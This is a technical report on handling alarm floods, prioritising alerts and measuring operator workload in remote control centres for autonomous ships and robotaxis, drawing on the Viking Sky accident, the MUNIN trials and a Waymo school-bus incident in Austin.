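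Some systems hold back minor alarms to protect people's rest. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes the cooling plant for a particle detector near Chicago. Critical alarms there reach staff at any hour, while non-critical notifications wait until business hours begin. The delayed notifications then arrive together, so the design itself creates a small burst of messages. A remote centre that does the same should send a summary of the conditions that are still active and leave the rest in the log.

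### Grouping alarms under their first cause

At about 08:45 on the day of the accident, 88 tank-level warnings appeared on the Viking Sky, and all cleared within two minutes. They almost certainly came from a brief fault in the air-pressure reference shared by the tank sensors. Grouping them would have replaced them with one message about the reference and removed more than half of the roughly 150 alarms on that four-hour watch.

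When one satellite failure affects six ships, the system can group the alarms into a single alert that lists all six. The operator still has to confirm that each ship has entered its fallback state, so the alert should not clear until each ship has reported or someone has checked on it.

Robotaxi operators could group requests by place and let one answer about a junction with failed traffic lights serve every car that approaches it. This would save a lot of work, but a wrong answer would also reach every car. Even a correct answer can become wrong within a minute if a police officer starts directing traffic. Shared answers should therefore expire quickly, and each car should still check the junction for itself.

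Finding the first cause is harder than finding alarms that belong together. The simplest method, putting the earliest alarm at the head of the group, would have put the Viking Sky's shutdown alarms above the low oil pressure that caused them. Different systems' clocks can also be out of step. NSIA found that the ship's automation system ran 96 seconds behind standard time and its video system 27 seconds behind. When 50 alarms arrive within eight seconds, errors like these make it impossible to order messages from different systems unless someone corrects the clocks first.

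Grouping alarms can hide one as thoroughly as suppressing it. If the low-oil message is in a closed list headed "generator stopped", the operator may never open the list. The heading should show the most serious alarm in the group and any that the presumed cause doesn't explain. The system should never add a fire alarm to a blackout group, even if it arrives in the same second as the blackout alarms.

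### Choosing which request to answer first

If operators answered the 480 waiting vehicles in order of arrival, a car on a railway crossing could wait more than half an hour. Answering urgent requests first adds little delay for the other vehicles, as long as few requests are urgent. If 5% are urgent, 90 urgent requests arrive per hour during the surge, enough to occupy one and a half of the 14 operators.

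A common way to order the rest is by time left, which is the allowable response time minus the time the request has already waited and the time an operator needs to handle it. During a burst, this rule alone can put a trivial request ahead of a serious one, as in the bulk-carrier scheme described earlier. Operators should therefore sort requests by severity first and by time left within each level. If it is already too late for an answer to help, the car should go to its fallback state, and the operator should return to it only if someone can still limit the harm.

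The queue also has to reflect how machines affect each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing the street could require moving particular cars first. Software that treats each car as an independent request cannot work out that order, so an operator might answer three cars at the back of a line and free none of them.

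Any ranking of alerts depends on what each machine can report about itself. A car blocking a fire engine may send the same request as a car at an empty junction. Emergency dispatchers therefore need a separate line to the centre, with its own staff, and the authority to move a car to the front of the queue.

### Reserve operators and smaller fleets

The centre would need 30 operators working without a pause to keep pace with 1,800 requests an hour. Few companies would pay 16 people to wait for a surge, so the reserve has to come from supervisors, trainers, staff on call or another centre. People who rarely do the job will probably answer more slowly and make more mistakes, so they should start with the simplest requests. Another centre can help only if its own fleet is unaffected, as it would be in a local power cut. A software fault may cause cars in every city to request help at once.

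Reserve experts can become a bottleneck too. The Fermilab plant sends critical alarms to a dispatcher who has a prioritised list of experts to call. This suits one plant, but if six ships had the same fault, all six calls would go to the same person.

The company can instead limit how many machines one event can reach. If every machine in an area might call at the same time,

largest number of machines = operators × longest acceptable wait ÷ handling time.

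Fourteen operators who each spend one minute per request can answer 70 cars within a five-minute limit. If all the cars in a fleet of 1,200 ask for help at once, most will wait longer than that, so they need to be able to manage without an answer. Ships can wait even longer. If a satellite failure leaves one operator with six problems that each take 20 minutes, the last ship waits 100 minutes before the operator can start on its problem. An operator's ships should therefore not all sail through the same storm or depend on the same satellite service, although the operator then has to follow several weather and traffic situations at once.

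Taking cars out of service works best before the queue of requests forms. Once streets are jammed, cars may not reach a parking place, and passengers have to get out wherever they are. In San Francisco, the first signals failed about five hours before requests surged. A company could agree in advance to stop accepting trips in an area when the electricity supplier reports a large outage. The company would lose fares when an outage turned out to be harmless, so it probably needs to set the rule before anyone has to decide under pressure.

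Ships at sea cannot reach port at short notice, so the equivalent decision has to be made before departure. The Viking Sky sailed towards a forecast storm with one of its four generators out of service, and NSIA concluded that the ship should have stayed in port.

### Fallback states that are safe to hold

Reserves may arrive late and sorting rules may fail, so a machine needs a fallback state that stays safe through the longest plausible wait for an answer, not just the average one. In the example above, a car would have to stay safe for at least 34 minutes.

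A car that stops in a traffic lane may protect its passengers for that long, but it can also block an ambulance. After an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency vehicles at the same time, a risk that Axios raised after the power cut. A better fallback is for the car to clear the junction, if it can establish that this is safe, and then park out of the way. It has to do this without a connection, because the event that causes the surge in alerts may also take down the network.

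For a ship without propulsion, the time available is roughly the distance to the nearest danger divided by the drift speed. The Viking Sky's crew dropped both anchors, but they did not hold, and the ship drifted at about four knots. At that speed, a ship covers 2.6 nautical miles in 39 minutes. If an operator ashore might need two hours to deal with the failure, the ship needs eight nautical miles of clear water downwind, or a backup that the same fault cannot disable. Extra generators alone are not enough. The Viking Sky had three running, and all were short of oil.

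Designers can test a fallback state by leaving requests unanswered in a trial and watching what the machine does for an hour or two.

### Tests of automatic sorting

Most methods for sorting alarm floods come from the chemical industry. *Optimization paper production through digitalization by developing an assistance system* (2022) lists several: grouping alarms, searching for the root cause, looking for sequences in past alarm data, and using diagrams of how one measurement affects another. It also notes that few of these methods were made for paper mills, where machines stop more often. Ships and robotaxis differ from chemical plants at least as much as paper mills do.

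Drawing such diagrams by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to generate them from alarm logs. *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) uses the order and timing of alarms to reconstruct how faults spread through a plant, and tests the method on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. A new ship has no past alarm floods to learn from, though sister ships could pool their logs.

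Computer-security centres also receive many alerts at once, and *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) groups them by linking related alerts in a graph. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports that researchers have used machine learning to predict from recent alarm history whether a telephone-network alarm will lead to a repair ticket. A fleet could use a similar model to rank its alarms, but the model would learn which alarms staff had acted on in the past. The Viking Sky's engineers routinely took no action on low-oil alarms, so a model trained on their records would probably have ranked those alarms near the bottom.

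Results from simulators may not carry over to real equipment. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors of deliberate disturbances on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. The detectors could raise false alarms no more than 0.1% of the time. On the simulator, the classical statistical methods detected six of the seven disturbances every time, and neural networks detected two of them at least 89% of the time. On the real data, detection rates fell by uneven amounts, and the neural networks did worst. The study did not test the sorting of alarm floods, but a flood sorter trained on simulated blackouts could fail in the same way. Even the 0.1% limit would allow 86 false alarms a day from each ship at one check a second.

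Language models are a newer candidate. In *OperAItor*, AI agents run a simulated plant and have to respond to the underlying condition instead of treating each alarm as a separate problem. The Viking Sky's engineers needed to do the same. However, the simulated plant has only 22 alarms, too few to reproduce a flood of 1,000.

Even an accurate sorter can hide an important alarm. Suppose five alarms in a flood of 1,000 are important, and the sorter hides 95% of the others but only 2% of the important ones. The operator then sees about 55 alarms, still far more than anyone can handle in ten minutes, and there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one of the five important alarms is hidden. Before relying on a sorter, a centre should replay real floods with known causes, including kinds that are new to the sorter, and check whether the alarm that revealed the cause stays on the screen. Operators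 should also be able to open the complete list at any time.

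## Presenting an alert to someone who was looking elsewhere

The alerts that remain after filtering and sorting often reach an operator who is busy with another ship. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) reports problems with this in trials of a prototype shore centre for MUNIN, a project that planned for six ships per operator. Four master mariners and a ship's engineer worked through five scenarios over two days. The operator had a dashboard for each ship, with nine panels per dashboard. Each panel had a green, yellow or red flag, which made 54 flags in all.

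One operator missed an alarm while concentrating on other tasks. A participant said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it." Even when operators noticed an alarm, they could not see how close a reading was to its limit or which way it was moving, and one had no sense of urgency until late. They wanted cameras and sound from the ship to check what the screen showed.

### What the operator has to learn, and in what order

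An operator who turns to an alert needs to know which machine it concerns, what is wrong, how much time remains, what the machine is doing about it and how to respond. The alert should name the machine first because people fill gaps in a message with whatever they were just thinking about. Someone who has spent twenty minutes on ship B and reads "cooling water high" will tend to picture ship B's engine.

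The example in this table is the pump failure described earlier, with invented temperatures.

| What the operator learns | How to show it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine | Fixed place on the screen; name first in the message | Ship C |
| What is wrong | Plain words, with the reading and its trend | Port motor cooling water 90°C, rising 0.5°C a minute |
| How long remains | Countdown | 9 minutes left to act |
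| What the machine is doing | Current mode and next automatic step | Running normally; will stop the motor at 96°C |
| What response is needed | A verb, next to the control | Start standby pump on ship C |

The countdown shows the allowable response time. A countdown to the shutdown itself would give the operator three minutes that do not exist.

Sound is the only channel that reaches someone who is looking at another screen, but it carries little detail. With a separate sound for each combination of six ships and three priorities, operators would have to learn 18 sounds. It is easier to use one sound per priority and follow it with the ship's spoken name.

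Colour works best when it means only one thing. In the MUNIN trials, yellow marked a condition that might need only attention, and red marked a critical one. If red also identified a particular ship, operators would have to work out each time which meaning applied. A word or shape should also show the priority, for people who cannot tell the colours apart.

Position on the screen helps only if it stays constant. When a list re-sorts itself as new alerts arrive, the line under the operator's cursor can change just before they click. Each ship should therefore keep its own area, and a separate list should show alerts in order of urgency without re-sorting while someone is using it.

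Porathe proposes a window, similar to his navigation warning described earlier, that opens automatically when a ship needs help. In his example of a crossing ship, a solid green line shows the chosen manoeuvre, dashed green lines show others that comply with the collision rules, and yellow and red lines show manoeuvres that break the rules. He developed the design at his desk during the pandemic and did not test it with operators. If the automation misdiagnoses the problem, the operator loses time on a clear but irrelevant picture, so the ordinary displays need to stay within reach. The window also should not cover the display for another ship that the operator is steering.

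### From one bridge to several ships

A ship's bridge holds equipment from many makers, each with its own alerts. The IMO's standard for bridge alert management makes these alerts behave alike and brings them together on one central display.

The IMO resolution's four priorities, from emergency alarm down to caution, determine how strongly an alert interrupts. A caution appears as a steady light or message, needs no acknowledgement and disappears when the condition ends. The alarm and warning sounds must be impossible to confuse. The resolution leaves most details of visual presentation to a separate IMO standard for navigational displays.

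The standard also sorts alerts into three categories by where the crew can deal with them. To deal with a category A alert, such as danger of collision, the crew needs the graphical information at a particular station, and the alert sounds only there. The central display shows everything the officer needs for a category B alert, so the officer can acknowledge it there with one action. The bridge team cannot acknowledge category C alerts. These include some engine alarms, which the engine room crew handles, but the bridge team can see whether anyone there has responded.

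The central display has to show at least 20 recent alerts at once, grouped by priority and then listed in order of occurrence by default. If more need attention, it must indicate this clearly and show the rest after a single action. New alerts must remain visible while an officer reads the history list. Officers can silence all sounds at once but have to acknowledge alarms and warnings one by one. They should be able to get an explanation of any alert on request.

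Most of this suits a remote operations centre, but a centre would have to change the rules that depend on there being one ship with people aboard.

| IMO rule for a bridge | What could happen with several ships | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| An alert's identity consists of equipment group, function, code and time | Sister ships send alerts that look identical | Add the ship's name |
| The display holds at least 20 recent alerts | A burst from one ship pushes out the others | Reserve lines for each ship |
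| One action silences every sound | Quieting one ship also quiets the other five | Silence each ship separately |
| Collision alerts sound only at the station concerned | The operator has no separate station for each ship | Open that ship's traffic picture with the alert |
| If a system loses its link, its alerts leave the active list | A ship with a fire alarm disappears from the list | Keep the last known alerts and show their age |

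The rule about lost links is the most dangerous to copy. When a link is lost on a bridge, the display raises a warning, and the disconnected equipment can still sound its own alarm a few metres away. Nobody would hear that alarm on an empty ship. For the same reason, a failure of the fleet display must not stop ships' alarms from reaching the supervisor. The IMO requires a bridge's individual systems to keep announcing alerts if the central system fails. A centre ashore needs a second route, such as a separate screen, for each ship's most serious alarms.

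Grouped alerts need a different rule too. The IMO requires all alerts in a group to have the same priority, does not normally let officers acknowledge the group as a whole, and has the group sound again whenever a new alert joins it. These rules are good protection against hiding an alert, but if the Viking Sky's 88 tank-level warnings had formed one group, it could have sounded 88 times in two minutes. A centre could instead sound a group again only when another ship joins it or a more serious alert appears.

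### Taking an alert and passing it on

On a bridge, officers can see who is dealing with an alarm. In a centre with several operators, one person may acknowledge an alert to stop the noise while the others assume that person is fixing the problem. The display should therefore distinguish between an alert that someone has seen and one that someone has taken responsibility for, and show the name of whoever has taken it. The IMO's category C is a useful model because it lets people follow an alarm that somebody else has to handle.

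The deadline for passing an alert to a colleague should be based on the alert's allowable response time. In the pump example, this is nine minutes, including three for diagnosis and the command. If the colleague needs two minutes to leave other work, the alert must reach them within four minutes. A centre that used the IMO's five-minute limit for repeating or upgrading unacknowledged warnings would pass the alert on a minute too late.

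The timer that passes an alert to a colleague should keep running after an operator acknowledges the alert. An operator may acknowledge a pump alarm after thirty seconds and then return to another ship in trouble. If nobody has sent a command after four minutes, the alert should go to a colleague. Both people then need to see who has control, or one may start the pump just as the other stops the motor.

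In the MUNIN trials, an operator who needed help asked a supervisor, who called in a captain or an engineer. The operator then briefed the newcomer. Man and colleagues list the centre's hierarchy among the obstacles to a shared understanding of the situation. Each step takes time, and the briefing depends on someone who may be under stress. The system can shorten this process by sending the newcomer the same five items, the recent trend and a list of what the operator has already tried.

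There may be nobody free to respond at the end of the chain. Interiano writes that the safety of Aurora's driverless trucks should not depend on an answer. If no specialist responds, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. An operator who opens the alert late needs to see at once that the truck has already acted, because advice about the original situation may no longer apply.

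### How long it takes to understand the situation

These deadlines are realistic only if supervisors can regain understanding in time, and there is little evidence on how long that takes. Man and colleagues were looking for design problems, so they recorded what participants did and said and asked them to think aloud, which would have affected their speed. Alarms sometimes came too late because the thresholds were badly chosen, and one participant complained that there was no "proper time to react". The trials show how understanding fails, but with five participants, one event per scenario and about two hours of preparation, they don't provide a response time that a designer could use.

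*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car when nothing was urgent. They took longer when they had been busy with another task. A remote operator will probably need more time, since these drivers already knew which car they were in and could see the road by looking up. The drivers may also have taken the wheel before they understood the traffic.

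For remote work, Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment comes closer to measuring how long an operator takes to understand a situation, but its average of 81.5 seconds covers whole interactions. Porathe's estimate that a distracted ship operator needs minutes is still a designer's judgement.

Robotaxi companies could supply much better data. Senator Edward J. Markey asked them how long a person takes to begin interacting with a vehicle after it sends a request, but his office's report gives figures only for the delay on the data link, which averages from 100 to about 300 milliseconds one way. Those figures don't measure how long an agent takes to understand a junction, which is likely to be many times longer.

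An agent's tools can shorten that time. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents see live pictures from the car's exterior cameras beside a three-dimensional view of what the car perceives. They can also rewind the available feeds. Comparing the two views can reveal something the car has missed, and rewinding can show the agent some of what they would have seen had they been watching all along. But comparing and rewinding both take time, and the street keeps changing while the agent watches the recording.

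Until better figures exist, a centre has to time its own operators. The alert should arrive during a task on another machine, and timing should stop at the first correct action, because the time to acknowledgement measures only how fast people can click.

### Showing how likely an alarm is to be true

A likelihood display shows how likely an alarm is to be real, using two or more levels of certainty instead of a simple on or off. Robert Sorkin and two colleagues tested such displays in 1988 with people who had to track a target while monitoring numbers. The alarms expressed likelihood through colour or synthetic speech. The researchers concluded that these displays can help people divide their attention between tasks.

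For example, the invented collision detector from earlier produced 10,980 alarms in a million one-minute intervals, and about 9% of them were true. Suppose the designer adds a second, higher threshold that only 0.1% of safe intervals exceed, and labels alarms above it "likely" and the rest "possible".

| Level | Alarms | True alarms | Share true | Alarms a day from six ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
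| Likely | 1,940 | 941 | 49% | 17 |
| Possible | 9,040 | 49 | 0.5% | 78 |
| Both | 10,980 | 990 | 9% | 95 |

The 17 likely alarms, fewer than a fifth of the total, now account for 95% of the hazards the detector catches, though the detector is no better than before. An operator can drop other work for these alarms and check the 78 possible ones at the next pause.

The benefit of a lower-level "possible" alarm disappears if operators learn to ignore it, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. So this alarm is worth showing only if it can wait for a pause and somebody eventually checks it. If it cannot wait, the machine should act on its own, for example by slowing down until the situation is clearer.

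Likelihood should not replace priority. A possible fire deserves attention before a confirmed fault in a cabin light. If colour already shows priority, words such as "likely" and "possible" can show certainty without confusing the two.

The words or numbers also have to be accurate. Porathe's sketch puts a certainty index of 98 beside the ship's chosen manoeuvre. If this means 98%, about 98 of every 100 such choices should be right, and a centre can check that against its records. But an index that was accurate on the open ocean may be too high in a crowded strait, where the system has less experience and the operator most needs to know how far to trust it.

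### A yes-or-no question in Austin

When a robotaxi is uncertain, it sends the operator a question, and the wording determines how much of that uncertainty the answer can resolve. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in which the operator's answer was wrong.

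At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the Waymo in the next lane, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

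Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence could explain the agent's answer. Neither seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan and the typical link delay for Waymo's American centres is a fraction of a second, far shorter than the events in the Board's account. The Board has not yet determined the probable cause.

The question itself leaves room for error because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "no" could mean any of the following:

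- the vehicle is not a school bus
- it is a school bus, but its signals are off
- the agent cannot see any signals in the picture
- the agent pressed the wrong button.

Only the first two would justify driving on, and only if the agent is right. The traffic may also have been misleading, since an agent who saw four cars pass the bus could easily have assumed they were allowed to.

A safer question would ask what the agent can see and offer the answers "red lights or stop arm", "no signals", "not a school bus" and "cannot tell". It would also state the consequence of an answer, for example that the car will drive past the bus if the agent chooses "no signals". The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* quotes Waymo saying that its questions are often multiple choice. The Board does not describe the answers the Austin agent could choose from.

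A longer list of answers takes more time to read, and for most questions about cones a simple choice is probably enough. The extra seconds are worthwhile when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In Austin, a wrong "no" sent an empty car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a wrong "yes" would have kept the car waiting a little longer.

### Catching a wrong answer

According to Markey's office, all seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin car did not. The difficulty is that a vehicle asks precisely when it is unsure, so it has limited grounds for rejecting the reply. It can still weigh the reply against its own evidence. Suppose the car's sensors put the chance of active signals at 90%, and agents answer wrongly 2% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is still

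0.9 × 0.02 ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%.

A car should not pass a school bus at those odds. If the car's own estimate had been 50%, the same answer would have lowered the chance of a school bus to 2%. Vehicles could therefore accept any answer that keeps them stopped, but require more evidence before acting on one that sends them past a possible school bus.

A second agent is one source of that evidence. Both agents would see the same camera picture, though, so a van that hid the stop arm from one would hide it from the other. Two "no" answers would therefore not reduce the 16% to about 0.4%, as they would if the agents made mistakes independently. The second agent should at least answer without seeing the first reply.

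Waymo says its cars keep using new information while they wait for advice and after they receive it. For a school bus, this should mean that any sight of a flashing red light or a stop arm cancels the permission to proceed.

May Mobility told Markey in a letter that its agents can approve driving choices the vehicle proposes. Agents then know what their answer will do, but if most proposals are sensible, they may start to approve them by habit. A centre can test for this by occasionally mixing in recorded scenes in which the proposal is wrong and no real car is waiting for the answer. Aurora records each session from the moment a specialist opens the tool, so reviewers can also find mistakes that harmed nobody.

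Better answers would not have prevented all the school-bus violations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator, describes a software fault in 3,067 vehicles. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on to get out of the way because their software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin agent answered "No".

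The regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether that remedy was adequate, because most of the violations it is examining happened after the update. Waymo replies that it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). To tell agents' mistakes from software faults, investigators need a record of each request that includes the car's estimate, the picture and choices shown to the agent, the agent's answer, and what the car did next.

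## Measuring operator workload in trials and in service

Records of requests and answers show what operators did, but not how close they came to missing something. An operator who answers every alert on time may have attention to spare or may be about to lose track of a ship. To tell these cases apart, researchers measure workload (the demand of the tasks relative to the operator's capacity) and situation awareness (noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next).

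### Rating scales

The best-known workload measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used it in 2024. People normally fill in its six scales after a task. The ratings in this table are invented and run from 0 to 100.

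| Dimension | What the operator rates | Busy hour | Quiet night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding and searching | 80 | 15 |
| Physical demand | Bodily effort | 10 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 85 | 5 |
| Performance | How badly the task went (high is worse) | 40 | 30 |
| Effort | How hard the operator had to work | 70 | 50 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress and discouragement | 45 | 75 |
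| Raw score | Mean of the six | 55 | 30 |

The raw score is a plain average. In the original version, the operator also goes through all 15 pairs of dimensions and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a dimension wins is its weight. If the weights for the busy hour were 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1, in the order of the table, the score would be

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures perceived workload on six scales, each rated from 0 to 100. The operator also compares the scales in pairs, choosing the one in each pair that contributed more to workload. The number of times a scale is chosen is its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings. For example, a supervisor might rate mental demand 80 (weight 5), physical demand 10 (weight 0), temporal demand 85 (weight 4), performance 40 (weight 2), effort 70 (weight 3) and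 frustration 45 (weight 1). The overall score would be (5 × 80 + 0 × 10 + 4 × 85 + 2 × 40 + 3 × 70 + 1 × 45) ÷ 15 ≈ 72.

The same answers therefore give 55 or 72, depending on the scoring. The quiet night scores only 30, which looks comfortable, but the operator was frustrated and had to work to stay alert. A centre should keep the six answers as well as the total.

A questionnaire at the end of a shift also makes short peaks in workload hard to identify. Asking operators for a single rating every few minutes or after each event avoids this. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 1 to 7 with 34 people recruited online. The participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones, reported the colour of one that vanished, and rated their workload. When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next,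 ratings tended to be as high as, or higher than, ratings for the same number of drones without a change. Accuracy hardly differed. A rating given just after a busy spell may therefore still reflect that spell. Asking for a rating also interrupts the operator, and the number alone doesn't explain the workload.

### Why no score marks overload

There is no general NASA-TLX score above which an operator is overloaded. Two recent robot experiments show why, since a score of about 33 was the better result in one and the worse result in the other. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people drilled with a remotely controlled robot, and partial automation cut their mean raw score from 61.7 to 32.9. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), 16 people scored 32.5 with a joystick and 18.3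 with a system that followed their gaze.

People rate a task against others they have done, so two operators can give different scores for the same shift. Researchers also change the scale. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) reports mean scores of 9.66 and 11.87 on a 21-point version. The higher mean converts to 59 out of 100 if the scale starts at zero, but to 54 if it starts at one. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) proposes a new questionnaire for people in partly automated cars, with eight subscales and 19 questions. It may suit supervision better, but its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the original.

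Workload scores are useful for comparing the same operators, using the same version, with different numbers of machines. A rise from 30 to 50 when an operator goes from three ships to six is a reason to look more closely, but a score of 50 by itself is not.

### Spare capacity and awareness

A second task measures how much attention the main one leaves over. For example, an operator supervising ships might also press a key whenever a small light comes on. Slower presses suggest less spare attention. Researchers can also measure how far the second task slows the first:

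slowing = (time with second task − time without) ÷ time without.

If an operator resolves a request in 60 seconds, but needs 75 while also watching a gauge, the second task increases the time by 25%. The lunar-arm experiment used this measure alongside its questionnaire. However, the second task adds to the load it is supposed to measure, and some people give it priority over the main one. In service, a centre could instead time routine work that operators already do, such as answering non-urgent messages.

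Awareness tests measure what the operator knows. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks questions with known answers, such as which ship is under manual control. SAGAT measures knowledge directly, but only at the moments when the simulation is frozen, and operators who expect questions may start to memorise readings. It also cannot be used with real ships.

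The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to judge their own awareness afterwards. They rate the demand on their attention, the attention they supplied and their understanding, and the usual total is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

Suppose an operator rates understanding 5 and supply 4 on both a calm shift and a busy one, but rates demand 2 on the calm shift and 6 on the busy one. The SART total falls from 7 to 3 although the operator understood both shifts equally well. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of ratings by licensed control-room operators in which demand and supply grouped with the NASA-TLX questions on mental demand, time pressure and effort, while understanding formed a separate group. A centre that uses SART should therefore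 report the three ratings separately, or it may count workload twice.

### Eye movements, heartbeats and logs

Eye trackers and heart monitors collect data without interrupting the operator. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* describes an attempt to use both kinds of data to predict the awareness of people who direct airport traffic remotely. In *Multi-vessel Monitoring*, Murai (2026) played back recorded voyages to a captain who watched four vessels while wearing an eye tracker and a heart monitor. Where the captain looked depended on how crowded the water was, but measured workload was stable. This may mean that four vessels were manageable, or only that the measure did not respond to the differences between scenarios.

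An operator's heartbeat changes with coffee, movement, poor sleep and worry as well as workload. For remotely controlled robots, operators' performance was a better indicator of workload than bodily signals, according to *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment*. Bodily measures are more useful for finding where a display fails, such as a panel that shows the alarm but that nobody looks at.

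The centre can calculate utilisation from its own logs, and designers often try to keep it below about 70%. The logs are easy to collect and cover every shift, but they record only clicks, so an operator who watches two ships converge for twelve minutes without touching anything appears idle. Utilisation averaged over an hour can also hide a peak, just as an average alarm rate can, so ten-minute intervals are more informative.

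### One, three or six ships

Arholm's master's thesis at Leiden University, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (2019), tested how the number of ships affects an operator. At the Dutch research institute MARIN, 13 men supervised simulated cargo ships in four half-hour sessions. Three had finished or nearly finished maritime studies, eight were current or former mariners, and two worked in port traffic control. Each had a half-hour briefing and 20 minutes of practice.

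The first session had no incident. In the others, which came in random order, another ship broke the collision rules, a ship appeared suddenly on the chart, or a rudder failed.

| Ships | Participants | Workload rating | Awareness rating (lower is better) | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 37 s |
| 3 | 4 | 2.58 | 2.55 | 25 s |
| 6 | 5 | 2.66 | 2.61 | 52 s |

Arholm concludes that workload rises and awareness falls when an operator supervises more than one ship. The ratings were consistent with this, but only the difference between one ship and six was statistically significant.

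Average reaction time was 15 seconds longer with six ships than with one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only four people per group had usable recordings, and individuals varied so much that the true difference could be anything from about half a minute shorter to a minute longer. The trial therefore neither supports six ships per operator nor rules it out.

The awareness ratings are also weak evidence. They correlated so closely with the workload ratings (0.94) that the two questionnaires may have measured almost the same thing. The awareness ratings also had no significant relation to how far the ships stayed from danger. When a ship appeared suddenly, participants took 65 seconds on average to react, and most had a collision or ran a ship aground.

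The displays were partly to blame. Arholm gave the centre no audible alarms or pop-up messages, so that participants would not depend on them. The only sign of a technical failure was a panel in the corner of the left-hand screen that turned red, and most participants noticed it late. The results therefore apply to a centre without effective alarms, and participants might have been able to supervise more ships in a better one.

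The most useful observations are errors that the ratings and reaction times did not capture. Three participants let a ship leave its track because they had forgotten, or not realised, that it was under manual control, and two of those ships ran aground. Selecting a ship on one display did not select it on every display, so some participants took control of the wrong ship. A trial should count such errors separately, because an operator can react quickly and still send the command to the wrong ship.

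At the end, Arholm asked how many ships one person could safely supervise. Answers ranged from two to more than ten. The most common answer was four, which only three people gave.

### Monitoring an engine room from ashore

*Advancing maritime technology* (2024) reports a study of how engineers monitor engine-room readings, the data on which machinery alarms are based. Sixteen marine engineers with an average of about four years at sea took part by video call. Each monitored one simulated engine room in four runs of nine and a half minutes, with two faults per run, and had to name any abnormal reading aloud. The simulation froze three times per run for SAGAT questions.

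The researchers compared a display that showed every reading with one that showed only the most important readings and put the rest behind a click. In the two easier runs, engineers detected faults about equally well with either display. In the two harder runs, those with the full display understood the machinery better and detected both faults faster and more often. The researchers suggest that clicking became a second task, which did little harm until the main task was difficult. If they are right, a display that looks tidy in a quiet demonstration can fail during a burst of alarms, so a trial has to include one.

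Every participant looked at the fault indicators at least once while a fault was developing, but some did not notice that the readings had changed. With eye tracking alone, this would probably have counted as successful monitoring. In the harder runs, some engineers gave the new reading correctly but did not recognise that anything was wrong. Questions about readings and questions about their meaning therefore need separate scores.

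The scores also need a correction for guessing. The study's questions about meaning had two possible answers, so an engineer who knew nothing would get half right on average by guessing. If operators answer 70% of these questions correctly, they probably know the answer to only about 40% and guess the rest.

The participants were professionals, which makes the results more relevant than those of an experiment with students. But they had only ten minutes to learn the displays, and each had just one ship to think about.

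### Experiments with drones and road vehicles

Recent experiments on remote supervision of drones and cars have slightly larger samples, but the participants are often not working operators. Wang and colleagues tested 18 postgraduates and research staff, who watched for vehicles converging on a simulated car or drone. They used screens, a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard, or both. Participants reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone, where hazards could come from 14 positions, than with the car, where they could come from eight. They rated their awareness higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone. This is plausible for awareness of a hazard's direction, but operators may feel well informed by the vibration even though it does not tell them what the hazard is, such as a cyclist or a van.

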